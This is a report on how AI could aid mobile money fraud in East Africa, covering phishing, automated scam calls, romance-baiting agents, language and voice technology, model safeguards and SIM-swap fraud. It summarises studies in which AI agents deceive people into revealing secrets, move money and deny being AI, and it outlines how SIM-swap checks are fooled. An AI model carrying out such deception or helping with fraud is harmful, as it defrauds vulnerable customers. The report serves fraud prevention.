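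Older people are a common target of phone scams. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked at least one link, about one for every 22 emails. The study had no younger comparison group and no human-written emails, so it doesn't show that age makes people easier to deceive or that AI makes the deception more effective. One of the twelve, a retired physician aged 85, said he had recently almost lost money in a real scam before his bank stopped it.

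These results apply only partly to mobile money. A click takes a second and costs nothing, while a mobile money victim has to enter an amount and a PIN, so fewer people will pay than click. In *Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2024) studied text messages, but they asked willing targets to rank messages written by GPT-4 and by people. A ranking measures how convincing a text looks, which is weaker evidence than a click that someone would pay.

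The personal details would also come from a different source. University staff have web pages that list their email addresses, but a market trader in Mwanza probably has no page that lists her phone number. A fraudster would need a leaked customer list, or a transaction book copied at a cash agent's shop, as in the scheme Wambugu describes. Such a record might hold only a name, a number and a recent payment, but that may be enough. Czybik and colleagues found that people with the most public information were the least likely to click, at 6.3%, partly because the models turned long profiles into vague emails. Short profiles produced short messages built around the few known facts.

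### Talking to the victim

*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest experiment to a fake customer-care call. "Vishing" is phishing by voice call. The researchers linked a phone line to speech recognition, a language model (GPT-4 Turbo) and a synthetic voice, and the system ran each call without human help.

Researchers recruited 240 English speakers online to play a secretary at an invented company and gave them a file of company information, some of it confidential. Each participant then took three calls on a real phone, without knowing that software was making them. Two callers asked for harmless information. The third tried to get a secret, for example by posing as IT support and asking for the secretary's password.

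The system got the secret from 124 of the 240 participants, or 52%. About two-thirds of participants found the conversations realistic. Education, gender, age and profession made no statistically significant difference to who revealed the secret.

The success rate was probably higher because the participants had nothing of their own to lose and were being paid to act as a helpful secretary. Real victims can also ignore an unknown number or hang up, whereas these participants had agreed to take the calls. The 52% rate is therefore a poor guide to how many customers would give a caller their M-PESA PIN. But the experiment shows that software from 2024 could carry on a deceptive phone call well enough to get people to comply.

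In some scams, the caller must use the information the victim gives as well as persuade them to give it. Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024), in *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, gave a voice agent built on GPT-4o a web browser and had it attempt five scams, five times each. In one, it phoned the victim, obtained a bank login and a one-time code, and moved money out of a real account, which took 26 actions and about three minutes. The agent succeeded in 9 of the 25 attempts (36%). Its success rate ranged from one in five for the bank transfer to three in five for stealing a Gmail login.

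A researcher played the victim and pretended to believe everything, so the test measured only how well the AI could click and type. It is less relevant to M-PESA than it first appears, because M-PESA has no web login to attack, and in three of the four common scams the victim sends the money herself. An AI caller would need to carry out fewer actions than in the bank scam but do more persuading.

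Many of the failures that Fang and colleagues recorded came from misheard passwords and usernames, and the voice system that Figueiredo and colleagues built often interrupted people who were spelling something out. AI models in late 2026 respond to speech faster and operate websites far more reliably, so the English results are best read as a minimum for what current systems can do. An AI caller can still easily mishear a one-time code over a bad line, but it can ask for the code again.

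### Following up for days

In romance-baiting, the fraudster befriends the victim over weeks of messages and then steers them into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations in Southeast Asia, most of whom had been trafficked. They then tested whether an AI agent could do the befriending.

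In one study, 22 volunteers, mostly people at or connected to the researchers' university, chatted on WhatsApp for seven days with two partners they believed were human. One was a trained person and the other was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The agent split up its messages, added typing mistakes, waited before answering and got back in touch after a silence. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI agent persuaded 46% to install it, compared with 18% for the human partners. Volunteers also reported more trust in the AI agent.

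The gap amounts to about ten people against four. The two partners also recommended different apps, a productivity tool and a puzzle game, and some volunteers may have preferred one. The human partners were university employees with six hours of training, not experienced fraudsters. Volunteers had agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day on each chat, so the AI agent never had to win their attention. The experiment does establish that an AI agent, using models that are now well behind the best, could pass as a person for a week with most of the people it talked to.

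The interviews may matter more than the experiment because they describe what criminals do. From late 2024 on, the researchers asked 34 insiders about AI, and all of them said their operations used ChatGPT daily. Workers pasted in a victim's messages and copied out a translation, a more polished sentence or a whole reply. This report classes that as AI-assisted fraud because a person still chose what to send. Fewer than 35% described pilots closer to AI-run fraud, such as automatic greetings or one worker handling several AI-drafted chats at once. Nobody described a scam run entirely by AI, and insiders said the main obstacle was that trafficked workers still cost less than the software.

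In one scam operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff contacted and befriended victims. Senior staff took over when it was time to ask for money, because managers didn't want a less skilled person to ruin weeks of work. With a mobile money scam, a fraudster whose AI agent bungles a request for KSh 2,000 loses only one call, so he has less reason to keep a person for the final step.

### Hearing Swahili, Amharic and Luganda

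An AI caller has to understand the answer it gets. Researchers measure speech recognition by word error rate:

word error rate = (words wrong + words missed + words added) ÷ words actually spoken

The error rate can go above 100% because added words count as errors. It also depends heavily on how people talk. In Nairobi and Kampala, many people switch between English and another language within a sentence, and systems trained on one language at a time handle this badly.

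*AfriSwitch* (Ashungafac, Awobade and Olatunji, 2026) tested five speech recognition systems on 61 hours of mixed-language speech in 16 languages, collected from online videos and podcasts. The best system, built for African languages, got 36% of words wrong on average. Its error rate was 25% for Amharic and 44% for Luganda. Google's Gemini 3.6 had an error rate of 45% for Amharic. Across all five systems, the average error rate was 38% for Swahili and 81% for Luganda, although Swahili speakers switched languages more than twice as often. The researchers told each system which language to expect, so a system without that information would do worse.

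Training a speech recognition model on the right recordings greatly reduces its errors. *WaxalNet* (2026) adapted a large multilingual model to spontaneous speech in 19 African languages and reached an error rate of 11% in Luganda and about 25% in Amharic. Ashungafac and colleagues tested a model from the same family on mixed Luganda and English without adapting it, and its error rate was 85%. The two tests used different recordings, so training may not explain the whole gap. Still, a fraudster who relies on a general AI company's model will get much less accurate recognition of Luganda than one who adapts a model or pays for a specialised service. Fraudsters have many models to choose from, as *PazaBench* (Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026) compared 52 across 39 African languages.

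A rough calculation shows what these rates mean in a call. Suppose a customer gives a six-word answer and each word has the same independent chance of being misheard. The whole answer gets through with probability (1 − error rate)⁶:

| Speech and system | Word error rate | Chance that six words all get through |
|---|---|---|
| Luganda, adapted model | 11% | 50% |
| Amharic mixed with English, best system | 25% | 18% |
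| Luganda mixed with English, best system | 44% | 3% |

An AI scam caller can tolerate some speech recognition errors, because a language model can often guess the meaning from half a sentence, and a scam follows a script. The fraudster's next line can be the same whether the victim says "I haven't seen any money" or "my balance is the same". But speech is harder to recognise on a scam call than on a podcast, because the victim may be using a cheap handset in a noisy market, and a phone line removes part of the sound. *TeleASR-Amharic* (2026) is a benchmark for Amharic speech recognition under telephone conditions, which are more relevant to scam calls than studio recordings are.

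An AI agent that works by SMS doesn't have to understand speech, because it reads exactly what the victim typed. It can also reach people with the cheapest phones. AI-run fraud in Luganda is therefore more likely to start with text than with voice calls. The same may be true in Kinyarwanda, though there is little published evidence of any kind for that language.

### Speaking and writing the languages

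Synthetic Swahili speech is already good. *The Thiomi Dataset* (2026) describes small speech models trained for ten African languages, one per language. Five native speakers of each language rated 50 sentences. Swahili scored 4.12 out of 5, in the range that listeners generally consider natural. Kikuyu scored 3.87 and Luo 3.71, which is acceptable but with audible flaws. The paper has no ratings for Luganda, Kinyarwanda or Amharic. Poor sound on phone calls makes victims harder for software to understand, but it also hides flaws in the synthetic voice.

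How well a scam message is written in an African language depends on which model the fraudster uses. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI judge to score the language of models' answers in ten African languages, including Swahili and Amharic but not Luganda or Kinyarwanda. The strongest commercial model scored 86 out of 100, compared with 99 in English. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, scored 8, compared with 74 in English. AI judges are also less reliable in these languages, so the exact scores deserve less weight than the size of the gap.

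This gap limits fraudsters because the models that write convincing Swahili mostly run on the servers of companies that can watch for misuse and close accounts. A fraudster who downloads a small model to avoid those companies gets worse Swahili. This protection weakens as downloadable models improve, and it has never applied to English, in which the downloaded models that Czybik and colleagues used fooled one reader in ten.

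### Cloned voices

Commercial tools can clone a particular person's voice from a short recording. The obvious use in mobile money fraud is to impersonate a relative who is in trouble and needs money. The voice experiments described above didn't test cloned voices, since Figueiredo and colleagues used ready-made voices and Fang and colleagues used the model's own voice.

People are poor at telling a generic synthetic voice from a human one. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 listeners 16 short scam openings, eight recorded by people and eight generated by software. Listeners were right 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing. Most of them judged six of the eight AI clips to be human and five of the eight human clips to be AI. They listened for pauses, filler words and emotion, but the researchers had put all of these into both sets. The study used only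 two synthetic voices and two American speakers, so it can't establish that people are generally worse than chance, but it gives no reason to think they can reliably detect a synthetic voice by listening.

Cloning a relative's voice adds work for a mobile money fraudster. He needs a recording of the relative, the victim's number, and the knowledge that the two are related. Social media might supply all three for some families. The clone must also speak the family's language, and a voice that sounds right in English may not sound right in Luganda. A crude text asking for money "to this number" requires none of this preparation. Cloning therefore makes most sense against a few people with more to lose, or for imitating one famous person to a wide audience, as in the fake Safaricom videos.

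### Whether AI companies' safeguards hold

AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, but in English the results vary by company. In 2025, Heiding and Lermen sent six models 40 requests each, of four types, for scam messages aimed at older people. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 helped least. Each of the other four models complied at least 70% of the time with at least one type of request.

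Safeguards are somewhat weaker in African languages than in English, though by less than refusal rates suggest. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models with harmful requests, including some about fraud. The average refusal rate fell from 78.1% in English to 62.7% in six African languages. Almost all of the drop came from models misunderstanding the request and answering something else, which rose from 6.1% to 20.1% of responses. Harmful answers rose only from 15.8% to 17.2%.

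Swahili was the most stable of the African languages, while models gave far more confused replies in Amharic, which has its own script. This confusion protects people only until models learn the language better, when some of the confused replies will become refusals and others will become help with fraud. Results for the best commercial model that Azime and colleagues tested suggest this can go well, since it scored almost as high on safety in African languages (97 out of 100) as in English (99).

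However, a fraudster can write instructions in English and ask for output in Luganda, so the English safeguards matter at least as much as the Luganda ones. Many scam messages also look harmless on their own, such as "I sent you money by mistake, please help me," which honest people write too. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through three widely used content filters, which flagged none of them. The models also denied being AI when instructed to.

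Companies can do more to stop scams by monitoring how accounts behave than by checking the wording of messages. An account that sends the same plea to 4,000 numbers is suspicious even if every message is polite. According to Heiding and Lermen, OpenAI says it has disrupted more than forty malicious networks, but the figure is global and doesn't show how many targeted mobile money.

### Cases in East Africa

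The clearest mobile money case is the set of fake Safaricom videos in Kenya, for which someone used AI to produce an executive's face and voice. This is AI-assisted fraud, but it isn't known whether people or software dealt with those who responded. Wakoba doesn't give the number of victims or the money lost. The Ugandan investment video that INTERPOL describes is also AI-assisted fraud, although it isn't specifically a mobile money case.

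INTERPOL also writes that criminals in Africa use AI to automate phishing campaigns. It isn't clear from this statement whether software also handles the replies, so the claim can't be graded.

INTERPOL (2026) warned in March that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods and that AI agents can plan and carry out whole fraud campaigns. It did not explain how it calculated the 4.5 figure. The experiments largely support its claim about what agents can do, but that claim does not cover how often anyone uses them this way.

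The public evidence of AI in East African mobile money fraud consists of faked videos, with no confirmed case of an AI agent talking with a victim. Police files and AI companies' records may well contain such cases, and calls by AI agents are harder to spot than faked videos. The Southeast Asian interviews give a reasonable idea of what to expect next. Workers there used chatbots for translation and replies well before anyone automated the whole job, and INTERPOL now reports scam centres worldwide.

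### What warnings achieve

In their phone experiment, Figueiredo and colleagues divided the 240 participants into four equal groups. One group got no warning, and the other three got increasingly strong ones. With no warning, 46 of 60 people (77%) gave the AI caller the secret. The most strongly warned group learned which information was confidential and that criminals had already attacked the company by phone, but 20 of 60 (33%) still gave up the secret.

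Warnings cut disclosure by more than half. That is probably close to the best a warning can do, because participants heard it minutes before the call, as part of the instructions for a paid task, while a mobile money customer may have seen the operator's advice months ago. Of the 116 participants who kept the secret, 48 didn't refuse outright. They offered to transfer the call or told the caller to send an email, which ended the attempt. Putting a caller off takes less confidence than accusing him of lying, which may make it easier to teach.

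The university trial's results are less encouraging for ordinary training. A week before the first phishing emails went out, everyone received training material and an instruction to delete anything suspicious. One in ten still clicked the personalised emails. Generic emails drew fewer clicks than in the university's 2024 exercises, with 4.1% of people clicking a password-reset message, compared with 5.3% and 7.0% before. Czybik and colleagues think awareness may have improved, but say staff holidays and unused accounts could also explain the drop. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show how much the training helped. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of the researchers work, recommends that training include personalised attacks and that organisations plan for some of them to succeed.

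Safaricom's campaign tells customers to stop, think and verify. Neither trial involved mobile money customers, and Wakoba gives no figures on whether the campaign has changed what people do. Software could also listen to a call and warn the customer during it, as in the simulated phone scam in *SCRIPTMIND* (2026). That would be hard to offer on a basic phone unless the operator monitored calls, which raises privacy problems.

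### Whether bad grammar is still a clue

Mistakes in a message still suggest a scam, but a lack of mistakes is now only weak evidence that a message is genuine. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), people with a moderate knowledge of phishing rated AI-written emails as natural and not very suspicious. They gave the emails 4.17 for realism, while another group gave 3.77 to examples from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. The Southeast Asian workers used ChatGPT to make clumsy sentences sound like an educated native speaker's.

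The advice to look for mistakes has lost less value in Luganda or Amharic, where cheaper models still write badly. But it will mislead more people each year, and a customer who has learned it may trust a fluent message more than she otherwise would. Safaricom's tips on spotting fake videos, such as checking for lips that don't match the sound, have the same weakness. Wakoba warns that good fakes may show no flaws and that real videos sometimes look odd.

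Advice about what to do holds up better because it works whether the caller is a person or an AI agent. A customer who gets a "sent by mistake" call can check her balance in the M-PESA menu instead of trusting the text, and if money did arrive, she can leave the sender to ask Safaricom for a reversal. Someone who hears from a relative in trouble can call that relative's usual number. A caller who claims to be from customer care and asks for a PIN is a fraud, whatever their language or accent. None of these checks requires a smartphone, but the customer has to end the call to make them, and an AI agent can keep calling back.

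## SIM-swap fraud

Calling a relative back on their usual number is safe only while they still control it. After a fraudulent SIM swap, the relative's phone loses service and the call goes to the fraudster. Unlike a scam call, a swap requires someone to change a record at the phone company, often at a shop counter, so an AI agent is limited in what it can do alone.

### How customers replace a lost SIM

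The network keeps a record linking each phone number to one SIM card. When a customer replaces a lost card, the operator links the number to the new card and the old one stops working. The customer keeps the same number and wallet.

In Kenya, a Safaricom customer can replace a SIM by taking an identity card to a company shop or, unless the line is locked, to a cash agent. A Safaricom fraud investigator told a court that a customer using an agent must be present with an ID card and the original PIN sold with the SIM (Kamau, 2024, *Safaricom not to blame for sim swap theft*). This PIN is apparently different from the M-PESA PIN.

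Customers can also request a replacement SIM by phone. A member of Safaricom's fraud team described the procedure under oath in *Odhiambo v Safaricom PLC* (2022), a case in the High Court of Kenya. Before carrying out the swap, staff ask the caller security questions, then text the number to confirm the request and ask the owner to call customer care if someone else made it.

Business customers have other remote options. K24 TV reports that the owner of a postpaid line can request a replacement from their own email address. Merchants who take payments through Kopo Kopo can buy a blank replacement card, photograph its serial number and send the picture from their registered line or email, according to the company's help page *How do I replace a lost or damaged SIM card?* Activation usually takes two business days.

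An AI agent could answer the security questions or write the email.

### What the number opens and what the PIN protects

Many banks and websites confirm a login or a payment by texting a one-time code, which is meant to show that the customer has her phone. The code goes to whichever SIM holds her number, so after a swap the fraudster receives it. Safaricom's *Sim swap fraud* warns that he can also intercept bank notifications and change the security settings on accounts.

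The fraudster can also open the mobile money menu, but he still needs the M-PESA PIN to send money from the wallet. The PIN is then the main remaining protection, and it fails if he tricks the customer into revealing it or gets the operator to reset it.

In the *Odhiambo* case, a Kenyan living in South Carolina lost service in July 2019 after fraudsters swapped his SIM. When he got a new SIM, he found that someone had changed his M-PESA PIN and that a cash agent he didn't know had deposited KSh 100. Safaricom told him he needed a new start key, a code for setting a new PIN. It isn't clear how the fraudsters changed the old PIN, but anyone who can get both a replacement SIM and a start key can set a new PIN without knowing the old one.

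Bank accounts are a more valuable target than wallets. TechCabal's *Kenyan court holds banks, telcos liable over $34,000 SIM swap fraud* describes how thieves took KSh 4.4 million, more than any M-PESA wallet can hold, from Mercy Kariuki, a Diamond Trust Bank customer.

Fraudsters swapped a Safaricom customer's SIM on Sunday, 6 February 2022. She reported suspicious alerts to Safaricom that day, but the swap still went through. A Safaricom shop restored her line on Monday, but on Tuesday morning she woke to messages showing that her bank account was empty. Over three days, the thieves had sent the money to other banks and to mobile money accounts in amounts under the daily limit (Sakwa, 2026, *Kenyan High Court Rules Safaricom and DTB Must Pay Customer KES 4.42M*).

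That daily limit was KSh 2 million. If it applied to all the transfers combined, the thieves needed at least three calendar days to move the money, so some of it probably left after Kariuki had her number back. They may have used the stolen number to set up account access on another phone, and that access would have kept working after she recovered the number. A customer who recovers a swapped line therefore also needs the bank to block the account.

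The bank said someone had entered her correct PIN for every transfer. It is unclear how the thieves got the PIN. The High Court held Safaricom and the bank jointly responsible in June 2026.

### Deceiving the customer

The fraudster can start by calling the owner of the number. In April 2016, a caller posing as Safaricom customer care greeted Pennah Wanjiru by name and asked for her PIN. The call lasted 438 seconds. Soon afterwards her line went dead, and the thieves took KSh 21,000 from her M-PESA account. Wanjiru denied giving the caller her PIN, but the High Court found that she had.

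The thieves needed her SIM as well as her PIN to reach her wallet. Kamau reports that they requested the swap through a cash agent. According to Safaricom, the cash agent should have seen the customer and her ID card. Either someone brought a false document or the cash agent skipped the check.

An AI agent could make hundreds of calls like this at once, while a person could make about 65 in an eight-hour day. But to use each stolen PIN, the fraudster would still need a blank SIM and a successful swap request to the operator. The extra calls would soon give him more PINs than he could use, unless he could also request the swaps remotely.

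Some swap rings collect details in person instead of by phone. Kariuki reports in *How fake SHA registration was used to target mobile money users* that in 2026 police arrested a woman who allegedly posed as a worker registering people for Kenya's public health insurance. Police suspect that she collected personal details for SIM swaps. An AI caller could try the same story by phone, but someone who meets the victim can also ask to see an ID card.

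Cash agents can be victims too. In July 2026, police arrested eight people accused of stealing more than KSh 1.2 million from a cash agent in Marsabit, in northern Kenya. Capital FM's *Eight Arrested After Alleged SIM Swap Scam Drains Sh1.2mn* (2026) reports that the group allegedly posed as customers, tricked the shop's operator into giving up control of its M-PESA SIM, and then got into the cash agent's bank account. Police told other cash agents never to let customers handle their phones or SIM cards. An AI agent could help choose a shop, but someone still has to distract the operator and take the card.

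### Deceiving the operator's staff

A fraudster can avoid the owner altogether by posing as the owner to the phone company. In August 2025, Dennis Musyimi pleaded guilty in Nairobi to fraudulently obtaining a replacement SIM for a number that belonged to the former head of the city's Central Police Station. The case is unusual in that a defendant admitted the swap itself. Walter (2025), in *Man pleads guilty in SIM Swap fraud case*, gives the prosecution's account, which runs as follows:

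1. One of two co-accused used the other's national ID card to register a SIM and activate a MobiGo, a handset that Safaricom outlets use to serve customers. Investigators linked the handset to the scheme. Both men deny the charges.
2. On 16 June 2025, Musyimi posed as the police officer and obtained a replacement SIM for his number.
3. He used the number to ask members of the public for money. The charges cover the period up to 19 June.

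The third step did not require the officer's M-PESA PIN, as the people who sent money entered their own. The swap made the scam harder to detect because anyone who called the officer's usual number to check would have reached the fraudsters. At the time of the plea, Musyimi was awaiting sentence, and the court had released the other two on bail of KSh 250,000 each, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *SIM Swap Suspect Confesses to Targeting Former OCS*. Prosecutors said the three belonged to a wider syndicate.

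An AI agent would be most useful for impersonating the owner once the fraudster has the number. It could write to everyone who calls or texts, in the owner's style, until the owner gets the line cut off. A replacement SIM does not include the contacts saved on the owner's phone, so the fraudster would need to get a list elsewhere or wait for people to get in touch.

*An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps* (2020) is the best-known test of whether phone company staff can be deceived. Kevin Lee and three colleagues at Princeton University opened ten prepaid accounts at each of five US carriers. Research assistants then phoned customer service, said the SIM had stopped working and asked to move the number to a new one. They relied only on the customer's name and phone number, plus whatever an attacker could easily arrange.

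The callers succeeded in 39 of 50 SIM-swap attempts. All 30 attempts at AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon worked, compared with six of ten at Tracfone and three of ten at US Mobile. In the successful swaps, callers never had to pass more than one security question. When they failed one, staff often offered another, so security depended on the weakest question.

An attacker could create the answers to some of the questions. Several carriers accepted details of a recent payment, but anyone could buy a refill card, add credit to the victim's account and quote that payment. Some accepted recently dialled numbers, and an attacker could get the victim to dial a number by leaving a missed call.

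The results are now out of date. T-Mobile told the researchers in January 2020 that it had stopped using call records to identify customers. In 2023 the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, adopted rules against relying on personal details, recent payments or call records to approve a swap. The rules also provide for account locks and customer warnings. The study covered only prepaid accounts at US companies, so its 78% success rate can't be assumed to hold in Kenya, but its criticism of security questions applies to any operator that uses them.

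AI agents make that weakness more serious because they can collect the answers, place the calls and try again with a different employee after each failure. In the 2024 experiment described earlier, an AI caller obtained a secret from about half of the volunteers playing company secretaries. Their role was closer to that of a customer service employee than that of an M-PESA customer, although real employees have procedures to follow and could lose their jobs.

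AI can help forge a convincing document for a SIM swap at a counter (see the next section), but the fraudster still needs a person to present it. None of the Kenyan cases described here includes a reported use of AI.

### Corrupt insiders

An employee with the right access can approve a SIM swap without being deceived. TechCabal's *Safaricom fires 113 employees over fraud as internal cases rise* reports that Safaricom's "identity theft" category of internal fraud includes SIM swaps and collusion between employees and outsiders. Safaricom classes issuing M-PESA start keys without permission as a policy breach. Someone who could both swap a SIM and issue a start key would give a fraudster the victim's number and a way to set a new PIN.

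Safaricom dismissed 113 employees for fraud in the financial year to March 2025, up from 95 the year before. News reports often give the year as 2024, but People Daily's *Safaricom fires 113 staff amid strengthened governance and ethics measures* quotes the period from the company's own report. The company investigated 113 cases and referred seven to the police, so court records show only a small part of insider fraud.

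About 47 of the 113 cases, or 42%, probably concerned SIM swaps. The misreported 327% rise was based on 47 SIM-swap investigations, and allAfrica lists another 57 investigations into policy breaches, which would leave nine for the third category, misuse of company assets.

The earlier numbers were much smaller. *Safaricom fires 24 employees for M-Pesa fraud* (Ngugi, 2022) reports ten SIM-swap cases in the year to March 2022, up from four the year before. As with the 327%, closer scrutiny may explain part of the rise.

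AI agents add least to SIM swaps that rely on a bribed employee. An agent could search social media for employees with money problems and send them offers, or keep track of what each insider can do. But an employee who accepts risks being fired and prosecuted, and has to trust that the payment will arrive and that the person offering it isn't an investigator. The bribe buys the employee's access, which persuasive writing can't replace. A fraud ring that already has such an employee has little reason to automate calls to customer service.

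### How many swaps are fraudulent

Safaricom has reported that 40 in every 750,000 SIM swaps, or one in 18,750, are fraudulent, a figure allAfrica dates to 2024. Arekahme, in *Safaricom Cuts SIM Swap Fraud to Record Low*, attributes the fall in fraud to stronger identity checks and AI-based fraud detection.

This rate is a share of SIM replacements, so a customer's risk is hard to judge from it without knowing how many replacements Safaricom makes each year. For every million replacements, the rate would give about 53 fraudulent swaps. The rate also depends on victims noticing and complaining, which can take months. A woman who had moved to the United States lost service on her Kenyan line in May 2024 but discovered the swap only when she came home that December, according to Kipkemoi (2026), in *DCI arrests SIM-swap fraud suspect in Sh450k M-Pesa theft probe*.

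Fraudulent swaps may have fallen further since then. Mwanaspoti's *How Kenyans lost Sh491m, cryptos via SIM hijack* quotes Safaricom's latest annual report, in which the company credits a new system called Single View with a 65% fall in fraudulent swaps. If the rate before the fall was 40 in 750,000, the new rate would be 14 in 750,000, or about one in 54,000. Safaricom doesn't give the earlier rate, so the 65% fall may not be measured from that figure.

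Single View runs 18 automatic checks before a swap, including whether the SIM is abroad, how the device has been used and whether the location fits a pattern of fraud. The system, not the employee at the counter, decides whether to approve the swap, so fraudsters have less to gain from deceiving or bribing employees. A check for SIMs abroad could also protect people like the two customers in the United States.

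The 65% figure comes from Safaricom's own before-and-after comparison. The company was also dismissing more staff over the same period, so Single View may not have caused all of the reduction. The figure is still the best available evidence that changing the replacement procedure reduces SIM-swap fraud in East Africa.

### In-person checks, locks and waiting periods

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecoms, recommends that operators do a biometric check, such as a fingerprint or face scan, before every SIM replacement (*Security recommendations to protect against Digital Financial Services SIM risks*, 2022). It also recommends that they photograph anyone who collects a SIM on the owner's behalf and keep the picture. The document offers these as good practice and doesn't measure how well they work.

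A fingerprint taken in a shop is hard for an AI agent to get around because a person has to provide it. Voice checks may be easier, since a fraudster might use a cloned voice over the phone. Safaricom encourages customers to register their voice as a password, which saves a trip to a shop, but how well its system detects clones isn't publicly known. INTERPOL says that operators in Tanzania and Rwanda have struggled to introduce real-time biometric checks.

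Safaricom customers can stop cash agents from replacing their SIM by dialling \*100\*100#. TechTrendsKE's *This New Safaricom Feature Will Protect Customers From Unauthorized SIM Swap* (2022) quotes the company as saying that the customer must then visit a Safaricom shop or care desk with an ID, or call customer care. Postpaid lines have this protection by default.

The lock would have blocked a swap like Wanjiru's, which went through a cash agent. It doesn't stop a corrupt employee in a Safaricom shop, and a convincing caller could still get around it through the customer care option. Techweez's *Six Essential Steps to Protect Your Safaricom Personal Data Online* (2023) overstates the protection when it says the lock makes a swap without the owner's knowledge "impossible". Prepaid customers also have to know about the lock and turn it on, so the people most easily deceived may be the least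 likely to have it. Comparing fraud rates on locked and unlocked lines would show how much the lock helps, and Safaricom presumably has the data.

The ITU also recommends that operators send a text or automated call to the existing SIM when someone requests a swap, then wait for the owner to agree. The procedure Safaricom described in the *Odhiambo* case was weaker, because the swap went ahead unless the owner objected. Someone who is asleep, abroad or out of coverage may not object in time. Kariuki reported the swap on the day it happened and it still went through, so a warning only helps if staff can stop the swap at once.

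A customer who has lost their phone can't reply to a text asking them to consent to a SIM swap, so the operator must eventually accept silence as consent or identify the customer in some other way, such as by fingerprint. A waiting period gives the real owner time to notice and object, but it also delays customers who really have lost their phones.

### Asking the network when a SIM last changed

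A bank can protect its customers even after the phone company has made a mistake. The ITU recommends that payment providers detect a changed SIM in real time and require further verification before a transaction. CAMARA, an open-source telecoms industry project, provides a standard way to check for a changed SIM. The bank's computer sends the customer's number to the operator to find out either when the SIM last changed or whether it changed within a given number of hours. If the change is recent, the bank can hold the payment or call the customer on another number.

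The most encouraging evidence comes from Mozambique. *Large-scale SIM swap fraud* (2019), a Kaspersky article by Fabio Assolini and Andre Tenreiro, reports that the country's mobile operators gave banks a way to check whether a number's SIM had recently changed. Most banks blocked transactions from a number if its SIM had changed in the previous 48 hours, and some used 72 hours. SIM-swap fraud then almost disappeared at the banks that used the service. The article does not give fraud totals from before and after, and thieves may have moved to other banks or methods, but a fall that large is hard to explain by chance.

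The Kenyan cases suggest which thefts a 72-hour block would stop:

| Case | What the fraudsters did with the number | Would a 72-hour block have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Kariuki, 2022 | Emptied a bank account within two days of the swap | Yes |
| Wanjiru, 2016 | Emptied a wallet soon after the swap | Yes, if M-PESA applied the block to its own wallets |
| Customer in the United States, 2024 | Emptied a wallet almost five months after the line went dead | Probably not |
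| Police officer, 2025 | Asked other people for money | No, because those people paid from their own wallets |
| Cash agent in Marsabit, 2026 | Allegedly emptied a bank account | Not if the thieves used the original SIM |

In the 2024 case, someone moved KSh 450,500 in two transactions on one day, which fits M-PESA's limit of KSh 250,000 per transaction. Kipkemoi reports that police have arrested a suspect. A thief can outlast any fixed waiting period if the owner doesn't notice the lost service, and an AI agent could track hundreds of stolen numbers until each period ended. But most owners notice quickly, so waiting is risky.

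The Marsabit case may involve a different weakness. Police called it a SIM swap, but their advice to cash agents suggests that the thieves may have physically taken the card. If so, the network would have recorded no change of SIM. The ITU recommends that payment providers also track which handset a customer uses, which could reveal that a stolen card had been put in another phone.

### The cost to people who really lose a phone

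Almost everyone who asks for a replacement SIM is honest, so even an accurate check will mostly delay honest people. Suppose a check catches 90% of fraudulent requests and wrongly stops 1% of genuine ones. At Safaricom's older rate, 750,000 requests would include 40 fraudulent ones. The check would catch 36 of them and stop about 7,500 honest customers, or 208 for every fraud it prevented. The check could still be worthwhile if the delay lasts ten minutes, but much less so if it lasts three days.

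Many customers use their phone as their wallet, so someone who loses it can't buy food with their balance or receive wages until the new SIM works. Techweez points out that a customer who has locked her line may live far from a Safaricom shop, but argues that the lock is meant to be inconvenient. A merchant who waits two business days for a replacement through Kopo Kopo may lose sales.

Replacing a SIM is even harder from abroad. A man in South Carolina spent KSh 200 on a new card and KSh 4,110 to have it couriered to him, and was without his Kenyan services for about a week. He sued Safaricom, and the court dismissed the case, according to The Standard's *US man who sued Safaricom for Sh4300 due to fraud loses case*.

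Identity checks can also help a thief if the operator applies them to the wrong request. Nation's *Ruling serves Safaricom dilemma over customer losses on M-Shwari platform* describes a customer whose phone was stolen. Safaricom required a police abstract, an official record of the reported theft, before it would block his SIM. The company argued that this was a prudent way to verify his identity. The High Court upheld an order for Safaricom to pay him KSh 452,868, according to Nairobi Law Monthly.

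Blocking a line should require less proof than replacing a SIM, because blocking a stranger's line causes a nuisance, while taking it over may let someone empty a bank account. An operator could block a line after a few questions and require a fingerprint or ID card only for the replacement. A customer who has just lost a phone would then not have to visit a police station while a thief tries to get into the wallet. The operator would still need to limit how many requests it accepts from one caller, because fraudsters could abuse easy blocking and an AI agent could request blocks on thousands of numbers.

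## Account takeover and false accounts

A fraudster who can't move a victim's number to a new SIM card can look for another way into the wallet, or open a new wallet under someone else's name. In one of Kenya's largest known mobile money frauds, investigators say a group registered thousands of SIM cards with false or stolen identity numbers and borrowed about KSh 450 million. Nobody reported the use of AI in that case, but software could now do part of the work.

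### PINs and codes given up under pressure

Customers reveal their PINs to callers posing as staff, to robbers and sometimes to relatives. Judging by the phone experiment described earlier, AI agents could probably collect some PINs too. But a caller in another town can do little with a PIN without also controlling the phone number. A robber who takes the phone and forces the owner to reveal the PIN gets both without using software.

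A thief who has the phone but not the PIN can try to guess it. Safaricom locks the account after five wrong PINs in a row, according to its help page *Check Balance*. If the PIN has four digits and the owner chose it at random, five guesses have a 1 in 2,000 chance of success. The thief's odds improve if the owner used a birth year.
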